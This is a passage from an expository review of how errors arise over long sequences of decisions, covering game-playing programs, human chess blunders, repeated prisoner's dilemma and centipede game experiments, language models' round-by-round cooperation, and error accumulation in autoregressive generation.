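With the oracle's help, the first error in Connect Four came at move 5.3 instead of move 0.87. This is close to the 5.6 expected if the remaining errors were spread evenly over the game. This type of player can therefore avoid the early weakness of the plain version.

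The larger Chomp board was easier to master. The only winning first move on the 10 × 11 board removes 72 of the 110 squares and leaves a small board, while the two winning first moves on the 9 × 10 board remove only 6 or 9 of the 90 squares. Square boards shrink even faster, because the winning first move leaves just one row and one column, and the first player can then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The plain version made no errors in the printed games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, although only one of the 81 or 100 possible first moves wins. A position with few winning moves therefore need not be hard if the winning move leads to a small board with a simple rule.

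On the 9 × 10 board, 26 games with the oracle-trained version still contained an error. The first error in each came at about move 12 on average, with a standard deviation of one move, in games that lasted about 36 moves. This looks more like one weak spot that many games reach than a general decline over time.

The last two rows of the table use positions that the researchers reached by playing random legal moves. There were only 34 to 56 such positions per game, so the percentages are rough. In Connect Four, both versions did worse in random positions than in their own games. On the 10 × 11 Chomp board, the oracle-trained version won every game with perfect play but chose a losing move in 6 of 35 random positions. Its per-step error rate is zero over the states it reaches by its own play and 17% over the random ones.

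### Misleading results in self-play

In self-play, a learned player estimates a position's value from the result of the game, which can be misleading if the players later make mistakes. In Connect Four, the player to move went on to win from 14.4% of the positions that the solver marked as lost for that player.

This should affect early positions most, because more moves follow them. Suppose each later move has a 3% chance of reversing the result. With five moves to go, the recorded result is wrong about 13% of the time. With 40 moves to go, it is wrong about 46% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Early estimates can therefore be poor even though AlphaZero trains them on final results rather than on bootstrapped estimates.

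The data only partly support this explanation. The oracle-trained version made fewer errors in Connect Four, yet players won from 17.4% of its lost positions. In Chomp, the plain version won from only 3% to 4% of lost positions and still opened every game with a mistake. Kong and colleagues consider a weak training signal a plausible cause but say they have not isolated it. Their training runs were also small. Trudeau and Bowling note that AlphaZero needed hundreds of millions of training samples to reach superhuman play on a full-size Go board, so a longer run might well learn to play the centre column in Connect Four.

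Zhou and Riis (2022) argue in *Impartial Games* that the problem is more fundamental for some games. In an impartial game, such as Chomp, both players have the same moves available in every position. Their test case is Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, shows who is winning. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses.

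The rule for winning Nim depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. Hiding a small part of a Nim position can remove all information about who is winning, whereas half of a chess or Go board usually gives some idea of who is ahead. A network that has learned most of the pattern in Nim therefore gets little reward for it.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style players on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, the network's value estimates correctly identified the winning side 90% of the time after 500 rounds of training. With six heaps this fell to just over 60%, and with seven it was close to 50%, the same as guessing. The seven-heap player still improved against earlier versions of itself for about 420 rounds. Near the end of a game, a search can check every continuation, so a player can finish well even if it cannot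 judge the opening.

Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in every legal position. The oracle-trained Chomp player on the 10 × 11 board behaved like a champion but not an expert. Its success also raises doubt about how far the parity argument extends. Kong and colleagues kept the network's design and changed only its training, so the design could represent perfect play along the lines of play that occurred. For that board at least, the difficulty seems to have been learning the right moves from self-play.

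### Chess endgames and distance to the result

Chess as a whole is unsolved, but tables of perfect play exist for all positions with up to seven pieces. These tables can be used to separate the effect of how late a move comes in the game from the effect of how near the result is. The two go together in Connect Four, but a chess endgame may still be dozens of moves from checkmate.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used these tables to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. They counted only errors that changed the result. They tested a network from very early in training and one of the strongest then available, each on its own and with a search of 400 simulations per move. The table gives their counts summed over six types of four-piece endgame, about 20.6 million positions.

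| | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network gave away a win or a draw in about one position in 29,000. It made no errors in the three-piece endgames. These rates weight all legal positions equally, including many that rarely arise between good players, so they are not error rates for actual games.

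Haque and colleagues then sorted positions by *decision depth*. For a winning position, this is the number of moves to checkmate with best play, counting both sides' moves. For a drawn position, it is the largest such number after a losing move. In the endgame with queen against rook, the strong network on its own also made errors at shallow depths, but the search corrected all of these, leaving only errors at high depths. Among these deeper positions, the error rate did not rise steadily with depth.

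A search helps most when it can reach the end of the game, because it can then replace the network's estimates with actual results. Further from the end, it must rely on those estimates, which can lead it to the wrong move. In one position, two king moves won, but the network gave a higher probability and a higher value to a third that only drew. The search kept choosing the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations. In another position, the network alone ranked the winning move highest, while searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a move that drew.

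*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) found that search helped less reliably in Go. The study tested KataGo, a strong open-source program derived from AlphaZero, on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve. On 22 difficult puzzles, KataGo's strong network chose a correct move 58.2% of the time alone and 73.6% with a search of 100 visits. With larger searches, up to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move with a small search but dropped it with a larger one, because the network rated several losing moves about as highly as the winning ones.

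### How often a position occurs in training

A network should do better in positions it has often trained on. Trudeau and Bowling note that AlphaZero starts every self-play game from the opening position and chooses moves at random only in the first few turns, so it trains on too little variety in late-game positions. From this alone, we would expect more errors late in the game.

Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, starts many self-play games from positions saved from earlier games or searches. In Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go, it learned faster than standard AlphaZero and beat it in direct matches. One possible reason is that it gets more practice on positions deep in the game. Another is that games started partway through are shorter, so the same amount of play produces more finished games and more independent results to learn from. They measured wins, not errors at each move, so their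 results do not separate these two explanations.

Haque and colleagues found a related pattern in Leela's network when it played without search. In four-piece endgames, the network made more errors at decision depths that few positions share. They did not count how often each depth occurred in Leela's training games. The number of positions at each depth in the endgame table is only a rough substitute for that count, because many of those positions may rarely occur in play.

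Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested Leela and Stockfish, another leading chess program, on endgames with up to five pieces. Leela's network alone spoiled 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, and Stockfish's spoiled 1.47% and 1.67%. In the queen-against-rook endgame, only about 5% of the tested positions were draws. Leela spoiled 4.6% of these draws and 0.8% of the wins, while Stockfish spoiled 9.6% and 1.0%. This suggests that rare kinds of positions are harder, although draws in this endgame may also leave fewer safe moves.

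Connect Four and Chomp provide strong evidence that how often a position occurs in training does not generally explain where learned players err. Every self-play game starts from the same position, so no other position occurs more often in training, yet the plain version in Chomp failed on the first move every time.

### How many moves keep the result

Errors are also more likely when most of the available moves are wrong. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, tested this on human chess players. They collected all positions with six or fewer pieces from about 200 million online games between amateurs and a million games from international tournaments. After removing lost positions, where no move can worsen the result, they had 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 from tournaments. They defined a *blunder* as a move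 that worsens the result under perfect play.

The share of legal moves that are blunders, β, turned out to predict human blunders well. The researchers fitted a simple model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players, which gives these blunder rates:

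| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Skill makes a large difference among equally difficult positions, but the difficulty of the position can matter more. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where 90% of possible moves were blunders than weak amateurs rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were.

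Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict whether an amateur had blundered, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders. Predictions based only on the share of available moves that were bad were correct 73% of the time, compared with 55% for predictions based on the two players' ratings and 53% for those based on the time left on the clock. Amateurs blundered much more with less than about ten seconds left for the rest of the game, but having more time than that made little difference. They also blundered more often on moves they spent longer on, probably because hard positions took them longer.

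These figures cover only endgames, so they do not show whether people err more in the opening or the endgame. But they do show how timing could appear to affect errors, since a player with fixed skill will err more at whichever stage offers the fewest safe moves. In Connect Four, only one of the seven opening moves wins. On the two rectangular Chomp boards, only two of 90 and one of 110 first moves win.

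KataGo's results show the same pattern. Many of the 22 hard puzzles that Husna and Müller gave it have only one or two winning moves. They also tested it on 126 positions from games that the solver had played out perfectly, many of which have four to ten winning moves. KataGo's strong network was correct in 94.3% of these positions, and in 98.3% with a search of 100 visits. Husna and Müller also point out that less of the board is left to contest as an endgame is played out. This and the larger number of winning moves both make a position easier, and their data do not separate the two effects.

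In a small check on the printed Connect Four game, leaving out moves where no error was possible narrowed the gap between early and late play but did not close it. The Chomp games on square boards also show that a player can learn to find the only winning move among many legal ones. Both the number of safe moves and how much of the game remains after the right move matter.

### Failing to finish a won game

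Under most of these explanations, play should improve as the end approaches. A winning player can still err late in a game if its training treats all winning moves as equally good. In 345 Go positions where a single kind of move gained the most, KataGo's strong network always kept the win but chose that kind only 72.8% of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo has learned to find any win and gives little weight to small differences between winning moves.

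One such choice has zero value loss under the definition above, but repeating it can turn a win into a draw. Chess players can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a player who keeps a won position but makes no progress may never win. Haque and colleagues did not establish how often this happens to Leela.

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained a transformer to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each legal move. The resulting player picks the move with the highest prediction, without any search, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people. But when Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the training data recorded a 100% chance of winning however far away the checkmate was. Several moves therefore looked equally good in overwhelming positions, and the player, which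 has no memory of its earlier moves to keep it to one plan, sometimes drifted between plans instead of finishing the game.

Drifting also gives small errors more time to accumulate. If each move has a 0.5% chance of spoiling the win, the risk is about 5% over ten moves and 39% over a hundred. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five had a predicted chance of winning above 99%.

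Sadmine and colleagues found a similar weakness in Stockfish's own network. Playing without search, with a queen and a rook against a single pawn, the network gave up the win in only 0.26% of winning positions. But the pawn was under attack in 87% of those failures, compared with 57.5% of the positions the network played correctly. Human players rarely miss the chance to take the last pawn, which would leave the opponent with only a king.

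## Repeated cooperation games: early slips and last-round defection

In a repeated cooperation game, the best action can depend on how the other player will respond, whereas the oracle's move in a solved game is correct against any opponent. Defecting may lower a policy's total payoff if it happens in one round and raise it if it happens in another, so we can't measure how often a policy errs by counting its defections.

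### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

Suppose two players meet for exactly ten rounds, and both know it. *Backward induction* solves the game from its last move to its first. Both players defect in round 10 because there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone. Nothing they do in round 9 can change that, so they defect in round 9 too, and the same argument applies back to round 1. Two players who reason this way get 10 points each, while two who cooperate throughout get 30 each. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013)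 notes that this result is often called the "backward induction paradox" because it doesn't seem intuitively rational.

The argument assumes that the other player will defect later whatever happens now, but many simple strategies behave differently. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. Suppose a player facing grim trigger cooperates before round t and defects from round t onwards. The player earns 3 points in each of the first t − 1 rounds, 5 points in round t and 1 point in each of the last 10 − t rounds, for a total of 2t + 12. Cooperating throughout earns 30 points, so defecting from round t changes the player's total by 2t − 18.

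| Round of first defection | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in total points | −16 | −8 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

The best plan against grim trigger is therefore to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points. Defecting from round 1 earns only 14.

How well a player can recover from an early slip depends on how forgiving the opponent is. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If a player slips against it in round 1 and cooperates in round 2, tit-for-tat retaliates in round 2, and both can cooperate again from round 3. If the player then defects in round 10, they finish with 31 points. The early slip loses them 1 point against tit-for-tat, compared with 18 against grim trigger.

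### Trembles and the cost of an error

Under backward induction, both players are supposed to defect from the start. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* raises the objection that it is then unclear what one player should conclude if the other cooperates in round 1. The answer depends on why players depart from the expected move.

In 1975, the game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed treating departures from equilibrium play as trembles, mistakes that have a small chance of occurring at each decision. He called an equilibrium *perfect* if each player's strategy remains a best reply when the others tremble with some arbitrarily small probability. Trembles at different decisions are independent, so unexpected cooperation in round 1 doesn't make cooperation in round 2 more likely. The other player should therefore keep defecting, and the backward induction argument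 still holds.

In Selten's theory, a tremble that loses 18 points can be as likely as one that loses 2. The political scientist Richard McKelvey and the economist Thomas Palfrey later developed *quantal response equilibrium*, in which costlier errors are rarer. Players make mistakes when choosing their best replies, and they take into account that others do too. In the usual version, if the worse of two actions is expected to earn d fewer points, a player chooses it with probability

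1 / (1 + e^(λd))

where λ measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At λ = 0 the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows the player approaches perfect play.

With λ = 0.5, a player facing grim trigger would wrongly defect in round 1, which loses 18 points, about once in 8,100 games. The same player would defect in round 9, which loses only 2 points, about 27% of the time. Both figures assume correct play afterwards. Mistaken defections would therefore come late. The same rule predicts early errors in the combination lock that Park and colleagues studied, because a wrong action in the lock loses least at the start.

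### Cooperating for the sake of a reputation

Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) treated unexpected cooperation as evidence about what kind of player the opponent is. Suppose the opponent in a 10-round game either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. A player who always defects gets 14 points against tit-for-tat and 10 against the constant defector. A player who cooperates in round 1, copies the opponent through round 9 and defects in round 10 gets 32 points against tit-for-tat and 9 against the constant defector. The second plan risks 1 point for a chance to gain 18, so its expected score is higher when the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above 1 in 19, or about 5%.

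A selfish opponent can work this out too, so it has a reason to cooperate early and pass for a tit-for-tat player. Two selfish players may then cooperate for most of the game and defect only in the last few rounds. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that this works if the payoffs satisfy some simple inequalities and either the game is long enough or the chance of meeting a player who isn't fully rational is high enough. The late defection is then part of the same plan as the early cooperation, rather than a sign that the players' judgement got worse.

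### The centipede game

In the centipede game, players move one at a time, which makes it easier to see when cooperation pays. There are two piles of money, one four times as large as the other. On each turn, a player either takes the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves the smaller one to the other player, or passes, which doubles both piles and gives the other player the next turn. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) gives the payoffs of the four-move version that McKelvey and Palfrey used.

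| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4, the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so should take. The first player, expecting this, should take at move 3. By the same reasoning, the second player should take at move 2, and so the first player should take 40 cents at move 1.

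This advice depends on the other player being almost certain to take. Suppose instead that the second player passes at move 2 with probability p. A first player who passes at move 1 and plans to take at move 3 expects 0.20(1 − p) + 1.60p dollars, which exceeds the 40 cents from taking at once if p is above 1/7. The threshold is the same at moves 2 and 3, where all the amounts are two and four times as large. There is no threshold at move 4, because passing there always halves the player's payoff.

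In McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), students played ten games each for real money, with a new opponent every time. They rarely took at the first move and became more likely to take as the piles grew. The table uses the counts in McKelvey and Palfrey's *Erratum to quantal response equilibria for extensive form games*. The last column is the average payoff from passing against these opponents and then taking at the next opportunity.

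| Move | Games that reached it | Share of players who took | Payoff from taking | Average payoff from passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | 7% | $0.40 | $1.06 |
| 2 | 261 | 38% | $0.80 | $1.40 |
| 3 | 161 | 64% | $1.60 | $2.18 |
| 4 | 57 | 75% | $3.20 | $1.60 |

Passing would have earned more on average at each of the first three moves, because opponents passed more than one time in seven, so following backward induction against them was a mistake. At move 4, the quarter of players who passed gave up half of what they could have earned, through error or generosity.

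The share of players who took at each move is a hazard rate, since it counts only games that had not yet ended. It rises through move 4, even though only 15% of games ended there, compared with 36% at move 2 and 37% at move 3. In the six-move version, the shares were about 1%, 6%, 21%, 53%, 73% and 85%. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies the same relationship to language models. It obtains a model's probability of taking at each of six moves, then multiplies the passing probabilities to calculate where games would end.

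### Why people take late

McKelvey and Palfrey first explained these results by suggesting that some players may be altruists who always pass. If players believe that a few opponents are altruists, selfish players have a reason to imitate them by passing early. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010) report in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games* that McKelvey and Palfrey estimated that players expected about 5% of opponents to be altruists.

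They and Mark Fey tested the altruism explanation using a version in which the total stayed at $3.20. The split started even and became more unequal with each pass, so both selfish players and altruists who value a fair split should take at once. Yet in people's first game, only 28% of six-move games and 37% of ten-move games ended at the first move. Quantal response can explain this better than altruism can, because people who sometimes err will sometimes pass.

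A model with errors alone does not fit the original game well either. The corrected tables show that plain quantal response predicts a 25% chance of taking at the first of four moves, far above the 7% observed. Adding altruists to the model lowers the prediction to 8.5%. Explaining play in that game therefore seems to require both errors and beliefs about other players.

Kawagoe and Takizawa propose limited reasoning instead of altruism. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, and so on. We can work through this for the four-move game, with level-0 players who toss a coin at each move:

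- At level 1, the first player never takes, because half of all coin tosses come up "pass", well above the threshold of 1/7. The second player takes at move 4.
- At level 2, the first player expects this and takes at move 3.
- At level 3, the second player expects that and takes at move 2.
- At level 4, the first player takes at move 1.

Each time deeper reasoning changes a player's strategy, the first take comes one move earlier, so backward induction appears as the limit of deeper reasoning. Kawagoe and Takizawa found that level-k models predicted people's first games better than quantal response models that include altruists.

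Experiments with chess players are inconclusive about the role of reasoning skill. Kawagoe and Takizawa report that Grandmasters followed backward induction perfectly in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's experiments. But none of the sixteen Grandmasters tested by Levitt, List and Sadoff (2010) stopped at the first move. The stakes may also matter. According to EconPort, an online economics resource, the first player stopped at the first move in 15% of McKelvey and Palfrey's games with higher payoffs, about twice the usual rate.

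### Experience moves defection earlier

Repeated prisoner's dilemmas show a similar pattern. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with a new one, in which more than 200 students each played 20 to 30 repeated games. The payoffs and number of rounds significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start, contrary to what backward induction predicts.

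With experience, players tended to settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperated until a certain round, as long as the other player did too, and then defected. As they played more games, that round slowly moved earlier. Backward induction predicts this *unravelling*, but it happened far too slowly to eliminate cooperation within an ordinary experiment.

Cooperation unravels because, at each stage, a player gains 2 points by defecting one round earlier than the opponent, though both end up 2 points worse off once the opponent does the same. If both players cooperate for nine rounds and defect in round 10, each gets 28 points. If one player defects from round 9 while the other waits until round 10, the early defector gets 30. Once both defect from round 9, each gets 26.

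A rising defection rate in late rounds can be a sign of learning. Players who have learned to expect defection in round 10 sensibly defect in round 9, even though everyone ends up worse off.

### What a reinforcement learner would learn first

A learner that bootstraps would also learn this game from the last round backwards, but it may have to learn to cooperate in the early rounds. Suppose a Q-learner with one-step targets plays against grim trigger, and its estimates of future reward all start at zero. Defecting immediately earns 2 extra points in any round where grim trigger cooperates, so at first it looks better in every round.

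No round follows round 10, so the learner's estimates for it can settle first. Round 10 is worth 5 points if grim trigger is still cooperating and 1 point if not. Cooperating in round 9 is therefore worth 3 + 5 = 8 points and defecting is worth 5 + 1 = 6, so the learner can correct its choice there. It can then correct round 8, where the values are 11 and 7, and so on back to round 1. Until the corrections reach round 1, the learner keeps defecting in early rounds, where defection loses the most points. It defects in round 10 from the beginning and continues to do so because it never has a reason to stop.

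Exploration could make learning much slower. Grim trigger defects for the rest of the game once the learner defects, so the learner can discover what round 10 is worth under cooperation only by cooperating nine times in a row, much like entering the right sequence in a combination lock. A learner that chooses at random does this in one game in 512.

If two untrained learners play each other and both choose at random regardless of earlier moves, defecting earns an average of 1.5 points more than cooperating in every round. They could then learn to defect in all ten rounds at about the same time, without first going through a stage of defecting only in the last. Whether last-round defection appears first therefore depends on whether the learner's partner already rewards cooperation.

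### How one slip echoes

Two players who both follow tit-for-tat cannot easily repair a slip, because each copies the other's last move. Suppose Ann means to cooperate in round 1 but defects by accident. In round 2, Bob copies her defection while Ann copies his cooperation. In round 3, Ann defects and Bob cooperates, and they continue to take turns defecting. Each gets 5 and 0 points in alternate rounds, so over ten rounds each gets 25 points instead of the 30 they would get if both always cooperated.

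The echo lasts until another slip interrupts it. If Bob accidentally cooperates when he should retaliate, they return to mutual cooperation. If Ann accidentally defects when she should cooperate, both players start defecting. With a probability ε of slipping in each round, the chance that a player cooperates in round t is

(1 + (1 − 2ε)^t) / 2

The process is the same as in Kääriäinen's sequence-prediction example, so the chance of cooperation eventually approaches one half, however small ε is. The players then spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points per round. Self-conditioning in a language model is similar, except that past errors influence the model directly instead of through another player's replies.

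A *generous* version of tit-for-tat prevents this decline by sometimes cooperating after the other player defects, which lets the pair return to cooperation. The table shows the chance that a player cooperates when both players slip 1% of the time.

| Strategy of both players | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 99% | 91% | 57% |
| Forgives one defection in ten | 99% | 94% | 92% |
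| Forgives one defection in three | 99% | 97% | 97% |

With plain tit-for-tat, defection rises from 1% to 9% over the first ten rounds and to 43% by round 100, although the players slip no more often than at the start. Defection can therefore rise over the rounds even when errors don't increase and nobody is planning for the end of the game.

Each act of forgiveness loses one point against a player who always defects, but it can save many more against another tit-for-tat player.

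### GPT-4's response to a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested how GPT-4 responds to a single defection. It played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, even when the researchers changed the order and names of the options or described the payoffs as dollars or coins.

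When told in advance that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. That was the most profitable response, because this opponent never retaliates. GPT-4's original behaviour might therefore have been lasting retaliation for the single defection, or exploitation of an opponent that kept cooperating.

In another version, GPT-4 was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and it resumed cooperating in round 3. This suggests that GPT-4 could forgive a defection, but did so only when the prompt gave it a reason to treat the defection as a mistake.

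### Round-by-round cooperation in 25 language models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on a much larger set of games. The set included ten cooperation games, four of them variants of the prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt contained the rules, the history so far and the total number of rounds. The table gives cooperation rates for five of the models, averaged over the cooperation games and the opponents each model faced.

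| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 66.7% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 67.2% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 66.2% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated about half the time in round 9 and almost never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most final rounds, whereas Affonso puts the usual rate for people at 10% to 20%.

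Opus 4.6's cooperation rate fell from 100% to 56.9%. The largest drop, of 29 percentage points, came between rounds 1 and 2, as soon as the model had seen its opponent's first move. The rate did not fall between rounds 9 and 10, so the overall decline does not appear to reflect a gradual move towards last-round defection.

### The effect of the opponents

Affonso had the nine most expensive models, including all those in the table except GPT-5 Nano, play only against scripted strategies. The 13 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, one that always defects and two others that always open with a defection. A model that reciprocates will soon stop cooperating with opponents that defect like this, which lowers its average cooperation rate even if it makes no mistakes.

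Affonso also measured how each model responds to the opponent's previous move. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a cooperation and 4.5% after a defection. About 28% of its decisions from round 2 onwards followed a defection, so the weighted average of the two rates is 68%, which matches the curve for rounds 2 to 10. If every opponent had cooperated in the previous round, the same response rates would have given an average of about 93%. The opponents' defections therefore account for most of the gap between the model's curve and full cooperation.

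Cooperation can also decline without hostile opponents. If two players each cooperated in round 1 and then followed Opus 4.6's two rates, cooperation would fall to about 59% by round 10, even though neither player knows when the game ends. An occasional defection after a cooperation sets off repeated retaliation, and a forgiveness rate of 4.5% is too low to stop it quickly.

These calculations use averages over several games, which may hide changes in how the model responds. Opus 4.6's cooperation rate fell from 72% in round 7 to 56% in round 9. The scripted opponents may have been defecting more often by then, or the model may have started defecting because the game was about to end. Plotting a curve for each opponent would help distinguish these explanations.

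The opponents' play cannot explain why Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in round 10. It cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round 9 and in none of 61 in round 10, although some scripted opponents, such as the one that always cooperates, gave it no reason to retaliate. The opponents' play does not explain GPT-5 Nano's curve either, since that model cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its opponent cooperated.

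The figures for individual frontier models are imprecise. Affonso ran each model only once per combination of game and opponent. A supplementary note gives seven runs per frontier model, but the percentages for Opus 4.6 fit the 72 runs listed elsewhere in the paper. With 72 runs, a final-round rate of 56.9% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 68%. The number of runs ranges from 56 to 90 across the frontier models, so the models may not all have faced the same mix of games and opponents.

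Cooperation also changed sharply between versions, so a developer's earlier models are a poor guide to how its later ones will play. Across all rounds, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

### Which defections are errors

The cost of each pattern in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma depends on the opponent. The table gives total points under the payoffs used above.

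| Opponent | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat, but defect in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 | 32 |
| Tit-for-tat | 14 | 30 | 32 |
| Grim trigger | 14 | 30 | 32 |
| Always defects | 10 | 9 | 9 |

GPT-5 Nano almost always defected from the start. This strategy loses 18 points against opponents who reciprocate, but earns the most against an opponent who cooperates unconditionally. If the only goal is to score points, whether early defection is an error therefore depends on the opponent.

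In round 10, the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 2 more points than cooperating if the opponent cooperates and 1 more if the opponent defects. If the goal is to maximise one's own points, Gemini 3 Pro therefore chose correctly in that round, and Opus 4.6 made a small error whenever it cooperated. If the goal is instead to maximise both players' combined points, defecting against a cooperator is the error, because it reduces the round's total from 6 points to 5.

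The average also includes games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In the commons dilemma, another of Affonso's ten cooperation games, everyone gets nothing if the players together take more than 70 units of a shared resource. A player can therefore lose by taking more, even in the last round, so some final-round restraint may be compatible with self-interest.

Affonso interprets the Claude models' persistent cooperation as cooperation for its own sake, partly because their written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even at the end. But Affonso acknowledges that the models may not apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate, in which case their cooperation in round 10 may be a failure of reasoning rather than a choice.

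Gemini 3 Pro's late defection looks much more like a choice. Its explanations frequently mentioned trust and reputation up to round 9, then shifted to strategy and defection in round 10. Changing the announced number of rounds would be a stronger test. If cooperation still collapsed in round 10 of a 15-round game, the more likely cause would be a problem with long histories. If the collapse moved to round 15, the model would be responding to the end of the game.

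## Controlled tests of language models on long chains of simple steps

Tasks with no opponent and one right answer at every step help test whether a long history by itself worsens a language model's choices. Researchers have built such tasks from steps that models almost always get right in isolation, such as looking up a number or moving one disk. If a model fails on a long chain of these steps, we can ask what the chain adds to the difficulty.

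### The argument that long outputs must go wrong

Language models are *autoregressive*, meaning that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In a 2023 debate at New York University, LeCun argued that this process must drift into error. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The version of his argument that Sinha and colleagues use is the p^H model, which assumes a constant error rate, independent steps and no recovery. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, gives an example with 10,000 tokens. With 99.99% accuracy per token, just under 37% of such outputs would have no errors, and with 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in 20,000 would.

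Researchers had worried about a related problem, *exposure bias*, for years before that. A language model is trained to predict the next token of text somebody else wrote, so the preceding tokens are always correct, but in use it continues from its own tokens, which may be wrong. The same mismatch affects a cloned driving policy. According to Sinha and colleagues, Ranzato and co-authors proposed in 2015 to train language models with reinforcement learning so that they learn to correct their earlier mistakes instead of adding to them.

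Under LeCun's assumptions, the per-step error rate stays constant throughout the run, whereas exposure bias should make it rise after the first mistake.

LeCun's assumptions are also open to challenge. Many tokens can vary without harm; a proof is just as correct if it begins with "thus" instead of "so". Lawsen objects that the calculation assumes models cannot recognise their own limitations and adapt to them. For instance, a model that writes out its reasoning may recheck a sum before answering. Researchers therefore need to measure how fast errors accumulate.

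### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested language models on long chains of simple steps, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, the model is given one word each turn and must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

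*Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. *Turn accuracy* is the share of turns in which the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. If a model wrongly has 47 and adds 10 to get 57, the turn counts as correct, so an earlier mistake does not by itself lower turn accuracy.

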